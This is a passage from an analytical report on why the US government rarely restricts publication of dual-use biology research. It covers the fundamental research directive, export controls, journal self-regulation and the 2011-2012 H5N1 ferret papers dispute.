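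Under the directive, the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded work of this kind, classification is the proper tool, and the agency must consider using it before awarding the grant. An official who is worried about a project must therefore make the formal case for classification or leave the results unrestricted, because the directive rules out an informal category of unclassified but restricted research.

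Scientists had "fought hard for this policy", according to *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a commentary in AIP's *Physics Today*. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole. The directive's last sentence does leave an obvious one, because it allows restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export control laws.

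The directive remains in effect. The national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed in a letter on November 1, 2001, during the anthrax investigation, that it still applied. Defense Department officials nevertheless kept adding restrictions to unclassified research. In 2008 the department told its agencies to stop (Aftergood 2008, *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*), and two years later it sent out a nearly identical memo (FAS 2010). Under new guidance in 2025, the department's grant officers were to presume that basic research is fundamental, and that applied research is too if it takes place on a campus (COGR 2025). In March 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown called the directive "still-current" in a briefing for universities, *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026).

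This protection is weaker than its long life suggests. A president can withdraw it without asking Congress, and universities have needed repeated reminders to get officials to follow it. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2013 that the previous year's policy on dual-use research might create "significant exceptions" to it. The July 2026 policy could also create exceptions if officials broadly interpret its sentence on public release.

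Recent federal efforts to protect research have focused on the people and institutions involved. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) sets out plans to vet research proposals for security risks, deny fundamental research money to companies with ties to the Chinese military, and reduce excessive classification. Such vetting and funding limits restrict collaboration but not publication of the results.

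### Export control of technical information

The Commerce Department regulates exports of goods, software and technical information that have both civilian and military uses, so officials can apply the same rules to AI models. The State Department has stricter rules for weapons. Commerce's list of controlled items includes all the pathogens and toxins in the 2012 dual-use policy and some of the technical information needed to develop or produce them, but not general knowledge about a disease.

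Sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". If a scientist in Wisconsin explains such information to a Chinese doctoral student in the same laboratory, the law treats the conversation as an export to China. Whether it needs a licence depends on the information, the student's nationality and institutional ties, and how the student will use it. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents.

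Prosecutors have used this kind of rule against an academic. J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, worked on an Air Force drone project and gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to controlled data. A jury convicted him in 2008 under the arms export law, and he was sentenced to four years in prison.

The fundamental research exclusion means that most university scientists never need an export licence for their results. It exempts information from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons. Information that is already public and manuscripts submitted to foreign journals are also exempt. American export law therefore left the bird flu researchers free to publish, but the Dutch government required one of them to get an export licence.

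The exclusion covers only information. The microbiologist can email the results of the vaccine experiment to a colleague in Rotterdam, but may need a licence to send the virus.

### How one clause can bring a whole project under licensing

If the microbiologist's grant requires the university to submit manuscripts for security review and lets officials withhold approval, the university loses the exclusion for the whole project by accepting those terms.

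The effects begin before anyone writes a manuscript. The university must work out which of the project's methods and results are on the export list, and which laboratory members are foreign nationals. It may need a licence before a doctoral student from China can attend a meeting about a controlled production method, or before the microbiologist can discuss the method with a co-author abroad. If the government refuses a licence, the student may have to leave the project. A mistake can bring fines or imprisonment. If an ordinary grant funded the same experiment, the university would probably not need a licence for either conversation.

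The Congressional Research Service described this problem in 2013, and a 2016 revision of the rules eased it somewhat. A project now regains the exclusion once all the restrictions on publishing it have ended. Scientists who voluntarily show the government a draft also keep the exclusion, as long as they follow any resulting controls. A project still loses the exclusion if it must submit to a review that can refuse publication.

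Voluntary caution has a similar drawback. If the microbiologist publishes the finding but keeps the method confidential, the method can become subject to export control. Sharing it with a vaccine developer overseas might then require a licence, even though publishing it would not have.

A review clause therefore burdens a university with much more than a delayed article. For every controlled part of the project, the university would have to police laboratory conversations and treat staff, many of whom may come from abroad, differently according to nationality. It would have to do this before anybody knew whether the results would be dangerous. Turning down the grant is usually easier, but that leaves the agency with less oversight than it wanted, especially if a private foundation then pays for the experiment without review.

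The government created part of this resistance. The Commerce Department wrote the exclusion and could change it so that universities could accept a narrow security review without forfeiting it. Universities would still object to censorship, but they would lose one of their strongest practical reasons for refusing such a review.

In 2006, Gorman proposed amending the export rules so that scientists would have to notify the government of research on select agents and some related microbes. Officials could then vet the work for security risks. This would have created something close to prepublication review without a new law, and Gorman saw it as a logical extension of the controls on the pathogens themselves. The government has not adopted the idea.

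The exclusion may also shrink by accident. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed barring grantees from using federal awards to collaborate with many countries. Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, argued that this would disqualify federally funded research from the exclusion (Zhang 2026, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*). The argument is plausible, because a ban on foreign partners could count as a restriction accepted for national security reasons. The budget office could reply that scientists could still publish whatever they found.

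### What the Justice Department advised

Government lawyers have long doubted that export law can require a licence to publish. In the 1970s the State Department's arms rules covered information about cryptography and required authors to get approval before publishing controlled data. President Carter's science adviser asked the Justice Department whether this was constitutional. John Harmon, the head of its Office of Legal Counsel, replied in May 1978 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on ideas that private scientists and mathematicians had developed. He thought a narrower review might be constitutional if it had precise standards and the procedural safeguards that courts require.

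In July 1981 his successor, Theodore Olson, considered a proposed revision of the arms rules. Olson thought the government could require a licence from someone who helps a foreign company make or use weapons, because the information is then part of a business transaction. But he thought a licensing rule would be presumptively unconstitutional if it applied to speakers who had no such connection and knew only that a listener might take the information abroad, which is true of almost any scientist at a conference. Later that month the office raised similar objections to a Commerce Department proposal, and in 1984 it repeated its concerns about the arms rules.

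In 1984, the State Department dropped the requirement for approval before publication. It proposed a similar requirement in 2015 but did not adopt it after critics objected on free speech grounds.

These opinions are some of the best evidence for the causal premise of the usual explanation. Government lawyers told officials that an existing publication control violated the First Amendment, and officials removed it. However, the removal took six years, and the dispute concerned codes and weapons, not biology. The opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind judges. In 2016 a federal appeals court voted two to one not to suspend the arms rules for a group that wanted to post designs for printable guns, without deciding the free speech question.

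### Editing papers from sanctioned countries

The Treasury Department came into conflict with journals through economic sanctions, which its Office of Foreign Assets Control enforces. Sanctions generally forbid Americans to provide services to people in countries under embargo. In 2003 the office told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which publishes many technical journals, that it could send papers from embargoed countries such as Iran out for peer review and accept them, but needed a licence to edit them, even to correct their grammar. The office reasoned that improving a manuscript was a service to its author.

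The same limits applied whether a paper's content was harmless or dangerous. In April 2004 the office reversed its position and allowed normal scientific editing. Publishers and authors sued that autumn over the remaining limits on other publishing work, and in December the Treasury issued a general licence that allowed most of it.

Kraemer and Gostin thought a First Amendment challenge to the original limits would probably have succeeded, but no court had to decide. The publishers could also rely on a statute. Congress had exempted books, articles and other informational materials from embargoes in 1988, and it strengthened the exemption in 1994. The Treasury's retreat therefore shows that publishers could defeat a control on journals, but it does not show that the Constitution was the reason.

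### Why most academic biology falls outside

| Scientific information | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| Classified information | Mainly officials, contractors and scientists who have accepted a duty of secrecy |
| Data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons | Anyone, unless officials have declassified the data |
| An invention described in a patent application | The applicant, if the Patent Office issues a secrecy order |
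| Unpublished information on the export lists that does not qualify for an exclusion | Anyone who would release it to a foreign national |
| Results of a project with an agreed security review | The institution that accepted the terms, if a court would uphold them |

A typical academic biologist has no security clearance, does not work on nuclear weapons, and intends to publish. Their university has usually refused any clause that would let a sponsor stop publication. They may work with a pathogen on the export list and still be free to describe the results to anyone, because the export-control exclusion depends on the freedom to publish, not on how dangerous the findings are.

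Except for nuclear weapons data, the government has no standing power to impose secrecy on a discovery that a scientist makes independently and wants to publish. Biologists can lose the freedom to publish through their own choices, such as taking a clearance, applying for a patent, accepting a company's confidentiality terms or agreeing to a government review.

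## Scientists' resistance and the offer of self-regulation

The third premise of the usual explanation is that scientists and journals resisted publication controls and offered to regulate themselves. Between 2002 and 2005, American scientists resisted in four ways. They refused officials' requests to journals, lobbied through scientific societies against rules that had not yet taken effect, turned down university funding that came with restrictions, and offered a substitute so that officials would have less reason to write a rule of their own.

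### Asilomar

Biologists who favour self-regulation usually cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where 140 biologists and other professionals drafted guidelines on genetic engineering, as Tu describes. Critics had been calling for regulation. In the Congressional Research Service report *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, Shea (2006) credits the agreement with calming many public fears.

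The participants at Asilomar agreed on how to carry out experiments, not on what to publish. A year later, NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants, so they were no longer voluntary. Both facts weaken the conclusion Asilomar's admirers draw from it, that scientists should write the rules before legislators do.

Physicists set a closer precedent. Before the United States entered the Second World War, they stopped publishing their results on nuclear fission for fear of helping Germany build a bomb. During the war, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council persuaded journals to hold back such work. Biologists after 2001 faced an unknown enemy and a threat with no obvious end, and far more scientists in many more countries would have had to agree to withhold results.

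### What officials proposed after the anthrax letters

In late 2001 George Poste, a former pharmaceutical research chief who led a Pentagon task force on bioterrorism, said biology had to "lose its innocence". *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that he wanted procedures to vet, classify or otherwise restrict some research and its publication. Poste also warned scientists that others might impose draconian measures on them if they did not start this discussion themselves.

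In March 2002 Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, told federal agencies to protect "sensitive but unclassified" information that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. His memo did not define the phrase. It dealt with information the government already held, but some scientists expected officials to apply the same label to government-funded research and then demand a review before publication.

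The Pentagon went further that month with a draft directive that created two categories of controlled information, "Critical Program Information" and "Critical Research Technology", covering both classified and unclassified work. The controls would have prevented or inhibited publication and limited access by foreigners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Proposes New Rules on Info Protection* (2002). Shea writes that the draft allowed for prepublication review of all Pentagon-funded research results, including those from basic research at universities.

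Scientists in universities and industry attacked the draft, and so did some Pentagon staff. Secrecy News' *Proposed Controls on Defense Research Critiqued* (2002) described an internal critique warning that people might face criminal penalties for publishing unclassified research. On May 9 the *Boston Globe* reported that the Pentagon would withdraw the draft because of "bitter opposition" from universities.

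The Pentagon draft that scientists defeated may have been milder than they thought. Secrecy News' *Pentagon Withdraws Proposed Research Controls* (2002) reports that one close reader of the 110-page draft pointed to a clause that probably exempted most openly published research. The newsletter replied that the draft was so hard to understand that it would still have frightened careful researchers into silence. The draft applied only to research connected with the Pentagon, so it would not have affected a biologist with an NIH grant.

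Shea lists objections to the draft's breadth, the risk of criminal liability, and the draft's conflict with President Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research, but none based on the First Amendment. The episode is therefore good evidence that resistance could stop a publication control, but it provides little evidence about whether officials feared losing in court.

In July 2002, scientists in New York State announced that they had assembled a working poliovirus from mail-order DNA. Representative Dave Weldon responded by introducing a House resolution that criticized the publication of research that might compromise national security. A resolution of this kind cannot become law.

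At a House hearing that October, the president's science adviser, John Marburger, denied that the administration was considering prepublication review of sensitive federally funded research and said it was mainly looking at information about infrastructure and law enforcement. But a month later the Homeland Security Act ordered the president to set procedures for safeguarding "sensitive but unclassified" homeland security information, and scientists feared officials would apply them to basic research. Tom Ridge, the secretary of homeland security, settled the matter in April 2003 by telling universities he had no plans to apply them that way.

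The government had therefore drafted one set of publication controls for one department's research and dropped it within about two months. It had also left open the possibility of wider controls and then disclaimed them. None of the official actions that Shea describes would have required a privately funded scientist to submit a manuscript to anyone. Scientists were resisting measures well short of a general publication mandate, so their success does not show that they would have defeated one.

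### Universities that declined the money

Even after the Pentagon's retreat, its contract officers still added restrictions to individual awards. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology refused contracts that required prepublication review. Duke University renegotiated some and rejected others. The University of Minnesota accepted a review clause in a subcontract that involved no classified material, because the main contract involved some and the sponsor wanted to check that no secrets were published.

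Marburger maintained that the Pentagon's clauses were consistent with earlier policy, and asked universities for examples. In 2004 two university associations sent his office a report documenting 103 restrictive clauses that a sample of 20 universities had encountered within six months. The Pentagon did not tell its agencies to stop using such clauses until 2008, in the memo that Aftergood reported.

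Refusing money works when the agency wants the research more than the clause. A university with many other sponsors can also refuse more easily than one that depends on defence contracts.

### The editors' statement of 2003

In 2002 some authors asked the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes many of the field's journals, to let them leave sensitive details out of their papers. The society insisted that a paper include everything another laboratory would need to repeat the experiment. Its president, Ronald Atlas, told the House hearing that leaving out methods would let errors persist and invite abuses.

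Atlas supported a code of conduct that scientists would impose on themselves, and the society set up a special review for manuscripts on select agents and any others that worried its reviewers. At Atlas's request, the National Academy of Sciences held a meeting on January 9, 2003, for editors, scientists and security officials. Penrose Albright, a White House official, told them that the executive branch would welcome clear criteria for telling dangerous results from harmless ones.

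Journal editors met separately the next day with some scientists and officials. In February the Journal Editors and Authors Group (2003) published their agreement as *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. Nearly all of them believed that some information was too useful to terrorists to publish, although they could not define it. They committed to dealing responsibly with security issues in submitted papers. If an editor concluded that the potential harm of a paper outweighed its benefits, "the paper should be modified, or not be published".

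This is in tension with their first principle, that papers must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work. An editor who removes a dangerous method may also remove the detail others need to check the work. The statement did not explain how to choose between safety and reproducibility, and it set no penalty for editors who ignored it.

The 32 signatories included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Poste and Eckard Wimmer, who had led the poliovirus experiment, also signed. Staff of the Department of Energy, NIH and the White House science office signed too, so it is hard to describe the statement simply as scientists defying the government.

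Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some observers nevertheless saw the editors' statement as a "pre-emptive strike" against heavy-handed federal rules. The timing fits that reading. The Homeland Security Act's instruction on sensitive information was less than three months old when the statement appeared, and two months later Ridge ruled out applying it to research. But before the editors met, Marburger had denied any plan for prepublication review. Anthony Fauci, who headed NIH's infectious disease institute, had also already proposed a committee of scientists, and perhaps journal editors, to advise authors in doubt. The offer of self-regulation may have changed officials' minds or given them what they already preferred.

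### The Fink report and a board without power

The National Academies published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in October 2003, though it is usually dated 2004. It is known as the Fink report after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired the committee and had also signed the editors' statement. The committee wanted scientists to catch dangerous work before it began. It listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or turning a biological agent into a usable weapon.

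The biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at universities would review such experiments and pass difficult cases to a national panel. Editors would still decide for themselves what to publish. The Fink committee wanted the 1985 directive to remain in force, and warned that a vague "sensitive but unclassified" category would drive talented scientists away from biodefence.

Critics objected that the scheme was not legally binding and did not cover government or industrial laboratories. The committee's list of seven experiments lasted much longer than its preference for voluntary rules, and most of the seven reappear, in different words, among the outcomes in the July 2026 policy.

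In March 2004 HHS responded to the report by announcing the NSABB, the advisory board that later reviewed the bird flu papers. The secretary of HHS could appoint up to 25 voting members from outside the federal government, who served alongside non-voting federal officials. The board advised every agency that funded life-science research but could not approve an experiment, stop a grant or block a paper. In 2016 the board stated that the government had no authority to require cuts to a scientific paper it did not own or control (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022, *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*).

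One of the first papers the board considered, in 2005, was about the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The board voted unanimously for publication. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

Tu doubts that authors and editors were as free as this suggests. NIH runs the board and pays for much of the research biologists want to do, so they might hesitate to reject its advice. This pressure is stronger on authors than on journals, which do not depend on NIH grants.

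### The milk paper

A few months earlier, the dispute over the milk supply paper had shown that a journal could refuse the government. In the paper, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled an attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. Wein had discussed the work with officials from HHS, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security the previous autumn. An HHS official then asked for the paper. Wein told CBS News that he sent it, heard nothing back and assumed there was no problem.

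PNAS gave the paper the special security review it had promised in 2003 and scheduled the paper to appear in late May 2005. Shortly before publication, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at HHS, wrote to Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, which publishes the journal. Simonson called the research a "roadmap for terrorists", as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported, and urged the Academy to keep the data secret. ScienceNow's *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper* described the request as unprecedented.

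The journal postponed the paper while Academy leaders met officials, then published it at the end of June without substantive changes. Alberts argued in an accompanying editorial that openly publishing such analysis could make the country safer. Wein thought the journal had been right to stop and listen. A spokesman said Simonson respected the decision but disagreed with it (Check 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*). Simonson also pointed out that HHS would have to deal with the consequences if the Academy was wrong.

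HHS had made a request but did not sue. The episode shows that editors were willing to overrule a health official's judgement on a security question, but not that they would have defied a court order. The magazine in the hydrogen bomb case obeyed the one it faced. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, concluded that the 2003 statement was not enough and that journals needed real guidelines.

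### How often journals intervene

The screening that journals promised in 2003 has hardly ever stopped a paper from being published. Rappert found that, in a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to ASM journals after the statement, three received an additional security review. Between 2005 and 2008 the publisher of *Nature* received 74,000 biology manuscripts, flagged 28 as potentially dual-use, and rejected none of them for that reason.

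An earlier count by *Nature*'s editor, Campbell, in *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals*, is higher because it includes routine checks. Senior ASM editors had examined more than 500 manuscripts on select agents and withheld none. PNAS had received over 100 manuscripts that mentioned the highest-risk agents and had not delayed or changed any before the milk paper.

The ASM system is among the most thorough. Software searches each manuscript for worrying terms, including the names of select agents, and staff answer a set of questions about how someone might misuse the work. The editor-in-chief reviews flagged papers and can send them to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the society's journals had never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns, though they had published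 some with an editorial.

Editors have occasionally asked for changes. In 2003 *Infection and Immunity*, an ASM journal, had some passages in a paper on botulinum toxin modified to meet security concerns, though ASM may not count this as redaction. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* notes that the best-known disputed papers, including those on the 1918 virus, bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox virus, were all published.

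Most journals have no system for handling dual-use papers. David Resnik and colleagues at a federal health institute surveyed 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. Only 7.7 per cent of those had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8 per cent had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. One editor who had handled dual-use manuscripts had never heard the term, and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

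Authors can also avoid journals by posting a preprint, a version of the paper put online before peer review. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which only 68 per cent of preprint servers did any screening before posting.

The low numbers could mean that few papers are dangerous, that authors drop or rewrite the worst ones before submitting them, or that editors don't recognize the danger. Rappert finds the rarity of flagged papers remarkable because the government spent billions of dollars after 2001 on biodefence, the kind of research most likely to raise concern. None of the published counts includes an independent check of the papers that editors passed, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

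### The case against self-regulation

Evans and colleagues argue that the scientific community is the wrong judge of whether a paper is too risky to publish. The risk depends partly on who might want to use the paper and what they can already do. Scientists are not trained to assess this, and some of the evidence is classified. Scientists and publishers also have reasons to favour publication, since papers advance careers and bring in revenue. Evans and colleagues cite Kennedy's remark about the 1918 virus as an example of an editor being ready to overrule the government's expert advisers.

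They conclude that the government is sometimes justified in restricting a paper, for example by sharing a dangerous method only with people who need it to develop defences. But they don't want officials to decide by weighing harms and benefits alone, because authoritarian governments use the same reasoning to silence critics. Any power to censor would need outside oversight and accountability.

Their point about knowledge is strong, and journals have only partly answered it by putting NSABB members on review committees. In 2003 Kennedy himself suggested a group of security experts whom editors could consult. The point about incentives is also fair, but officials have incentives too. An official who clears a paper that later helps an attacker may lose their career, while nobody will blame one who suppresses a useful paper, because few people will know what it contained. Simonson worried about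 the consequences for HHS if the milk paper helped a terrorist. HHS would have faced much milder consequences if a dairy had stayed vulnerable because nobody read the paper.

Even if the critics are right, self-regulation could still have averted a mandate. It only had to satisfy officials at the time.

### Why resistance succeeded only over publication

Scientists also objected, unsuccessfully, to controls on pathogens and funding. When the CDC posted its select agent rule in December 2002, science advocates noted its cost and its bans on certain experiments. According to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*, the government expected each institution to spend between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year and had counted 1,653 laboratories with listed agents. Some safety experts had predicted that only 200 to 250 would have to comply. Two months before the rule was posted, Atlas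 had warned Congress that careless controls on pathogens could harm important research. The rules took effect anyway. Because the scientists were objecting to cost and scope rather than opposing all regulation, this case is a fairly weak test of what resistance could achieve.

The fight over gain-of-function research was harder. In its 2023 response to the White House, *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, the ASM supported stronger oversight but feared broad, vague definitions. It asked for exemptions for vaccine development and offered its journals' screening as a model for other publishers. It also preferred judging each project's risk to relying on a list of pathogens. The July 2026 policy dropped the list but replaced it with the kind of broad categories the ASM had feared.

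The policy went ahead despite scientists' objections. The society responded that the policy would impede the country's ability to deal with infectious disease, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Other scientists were more divided. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

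Scientists had less leverage in these disputes. A laboratory that refuses to register can lose its pathogens, and its staff can go to prison. Universities can't put pressure on the government by declining grants when it wants the research to stop, because declining them helps it do that. Scientists' remaining option was to lobby officials, who can ignore them.

Officials who want to keep a paper out of print, by contrast, need the cooperation of a journal they neither fund nor license. Many journals and authors are foreign. According to Campbell, 60 per cent of submissions to ASM journals had international or non-US authors. If American editors had accepted federal review, some of these authors could have sent their papers elsewhere.

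Scientists could also offer a believable substitute for government control of publication, since editors already read every manuscript and could add a security check with little extra work. They had no comparable substitute for the select agent rules, because a scientific society cannot search FBI databases or seize a vial. Funding agencies already decide which projects to support, so they don't need a substitute for their own judgement.

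The press was a less dependable ally. News organizations fought the main cases on prior restraint and have their own reasons to oppose government censorship, and the Reporters Committee followed the milk paper dispute. An American Library Association official who worked on intellectual freedom signed the editors' statement. But journalists can oppose an official ban and still think a paper should not have appeared. Inside Higher Ed reported that after *Science* published the 1918 virus work, a *New York Times* editorial attacked the release of dangerous information.

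## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012 as a test

In December 2011 the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu. This is the closest the government has come to restricting a publication in biology. Four months later it dropped the request, and the journals published both papers with their methods. If the usual explanation is right, the government dropped the request because of the First Amendment or scientists' resistance.

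### Two papers and a request

The virus, H5N1, rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it had died. Nobody knew whether it could spread easily from person to person. In 2006 a panel of experts convened by NIH made this question a priority, and NIH then funded several projects to answer it. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that members paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published in *Nature*.

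Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so some scientists had heard the findings before any official reviewed them.

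On October 12, eight members of the NSABB received copies of both papers, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the board soon joined the review. After more than 24 hours of conference calls, the board unanimously recommended on November 21 that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. Its members later explained in an article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), that they had found the risk to the public "of unusually high magnitude". One of them, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, had worried that redacting these papers would lead to redacting others, but he supported it because he decided that the experiments were too easy to repeat.

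HHS accepted the advice, and on December 20 NIH announced that the department had passed these "non-binding recommendations" to the authors and editors. HHS could not have gone much further on its own. It has no authority over publishers, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and a journal had turned it down in 2005 over the milk paper. Officials also could not easily have used classification to suppress papers that the authors already held. In its announcement, NIH did not mention the First Amendment or express any wish for stronger powers.

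At that stage the department hardly needed to compel anyone, since both journals held the papers back voluntarily. Their editors had not agreed to redact them and said they would decide once the government explained how genuine researchers could get the missing details, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The editors of *Science* also suggested that knowledge of the virus could speed up new treatments, in a statement quoted in National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?*. The Dutch authors Fouchier and Osterhaus (2012) wrote in *The fight over flu* that they were not questioning the recommendation itself, but objected that scientists everywhere seemed to be following one country's advice.

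In March 2012, while the papers were on hold, the lawyers Kraemer and Gostin wrote that the request did not violate the First Amendment, because the journals were free to refuse it. They said the government "could have violated the First Amendment" if it had compelled the journals to withhold the papers or made the researchers fear for their funding. They added that even an informal threat to prosecute a publisher can be unconstitutional.

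Two academics gave this opinion more than two months after the request, so it is not evidence of what officials were thinking when they made the request. A department would have been careful to call its recommendations non-binding whether it had received such legal advice or simply knew it had no power over journals.

### A promise the government could not keep

NIH said with the request that the government was setting up a secure way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as scientists who track flu viruses, but no such system existed. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need such a system. He says he told the NSABB, to no effect. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said that working out how to distribute sensitive information was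 "not our job".

The board had already recommended in 2007 that the government develop strategies for communicating sensitive research, including restricted publication. According to Scientific American, officials largely ignored the board's recommendations because scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures. If so, that resistance affected the outcome indirectly, by leaving the government without a way to restrict part of a paper when the bird flu papers appeared years later.

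On January 20, 2012, the two research teams and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which eventually lasted a year. US agencies said they would observe it too. The pause did not cover publication, but it gave governments time to discuss what to do with the papers while the experiments were stopped.

The government also had to consider the countries where the virus was circulating. Under an agreement that members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2011, countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses, and recipients share the benefits of studying them. The WHO warned on December 30 that the new research must not undermine this arrangement. In countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, redaction sounded like a decision to keep useful information from them.

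This was a weak legal duty, because the WHO itself acknowledged that the scientists had received their samples before negotiations on the agreement began. It still mattered in practice, because a country that felt cheated could stop sending samples, and the US government could not make it start again.

The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on February 16 and 17, including the researchers and representatives of countries with the virus. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. They saw no quick way to share the details with health workers and scientists in many countries while keeping those details secret. Some also thought a skilled scientist could work out the redacted details, because the methods were not new. The group preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to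 explain the research to the public.

Most people at the meeting were academic flu researchers, so their preference for publication is unsurprising. But their practical objections are hard to dismiss, and American officials soon reached a similar conclusion. HHS said on February 17 that it stood by its December position. Five days later, *Nature*'s editors supported publishing the papers in full after the safety review was complete, as CIDRAP News' *Nature calls for publishing full H5N1 studies, pending safety review* (2012) reported.

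### The board changes its advice

The authors revised their papers, and HHS called the NSABB back for a closed meeting on March 29 and 30. On the first day, the government released its policy for reviewing the dual-use research it funds. Officials therefore had a binding policy for future projects while they reconsidered a voluntary measure for these two papers.

Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly, and that trying to do so could endanger the virus-sharing agreement. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, told NPR that members heard of "various legal and security impediments" to giving the details only to some people, in remarks reposted by Homeland Security Consultancy (2012). Selective sharing was awkward even at the meeting, where foreign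 experts could read the revised papers only under special American and Dutch export licences and had to hand back their paper copies, according to NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012).

Law was therefore an obstacle, but officials cited laws on sharing secrets rather than on censoring the press. Redacting the papers could have made their methods subject to US export licensing, which full publication avoided.

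With redaction ruled out, the board had to choose between full publication and none. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) set out the disagreement over Fouchier's paper.

| Issue | The 12 members in favour | The 6 members against |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of misuse | The revised paper would not make misuse possible in the near term | It would |
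| Value for public health | The findings could improve monitoring of the virus and decisions about vaccine stockpiles | The benefits were unlikely to come soon, and the findings might distract from changes that matter more in nature |
| Relations with other countries | Withholding the findings could damage cooperation against a pandemic | Cooperation was essential, but did not justify publishing this paper |

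Some members had changed their view of the danger. According to slides by Patterson (2012), the NIH official responsible for the board, the revised paper made clear that Fouchier's virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. But David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, saw no new data that made him think the virus was less dangerous. Keim said that even the 12 members who voted for publication were uneasy about how uncertain the danger was.

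The lower risk may be enough to explain the vote on Kawaoka's paper, since even the dissenters thought his virus less threatening, but it cannot fully explain the vote on Fouchier's. Keim and several other members said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish both papers with controlled access to some of the data. The lack of a system for controlling access therefore probably changed the board's advice, whatever members thought of the new evidence.

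HHS accepted the new recommendation in April. Collins (2012) wrote in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the decision took account of "relevant U.S. law, international obligations" and an analysis of the risks and benefits. He did not name the law. He could have meant the First Amendment, but the legal difficulties reported from the meeting all concerned selective sharing. NHPR's *First Of Controversial Bird Flu Studies Is Published* also reports that officials could not find a legal way to give the details only to those who needed them.

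*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted the required export licence. The US government never sought an injunction, so the authors and journals had no order to challenge in court.

### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. On April 12 he wrote to Amy Patterson that the agenda and speakers for the March meeting had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials had cared more about getting the government out of a dilemma than about weighing the risks and benefits, but he did not allege a sinister motive.

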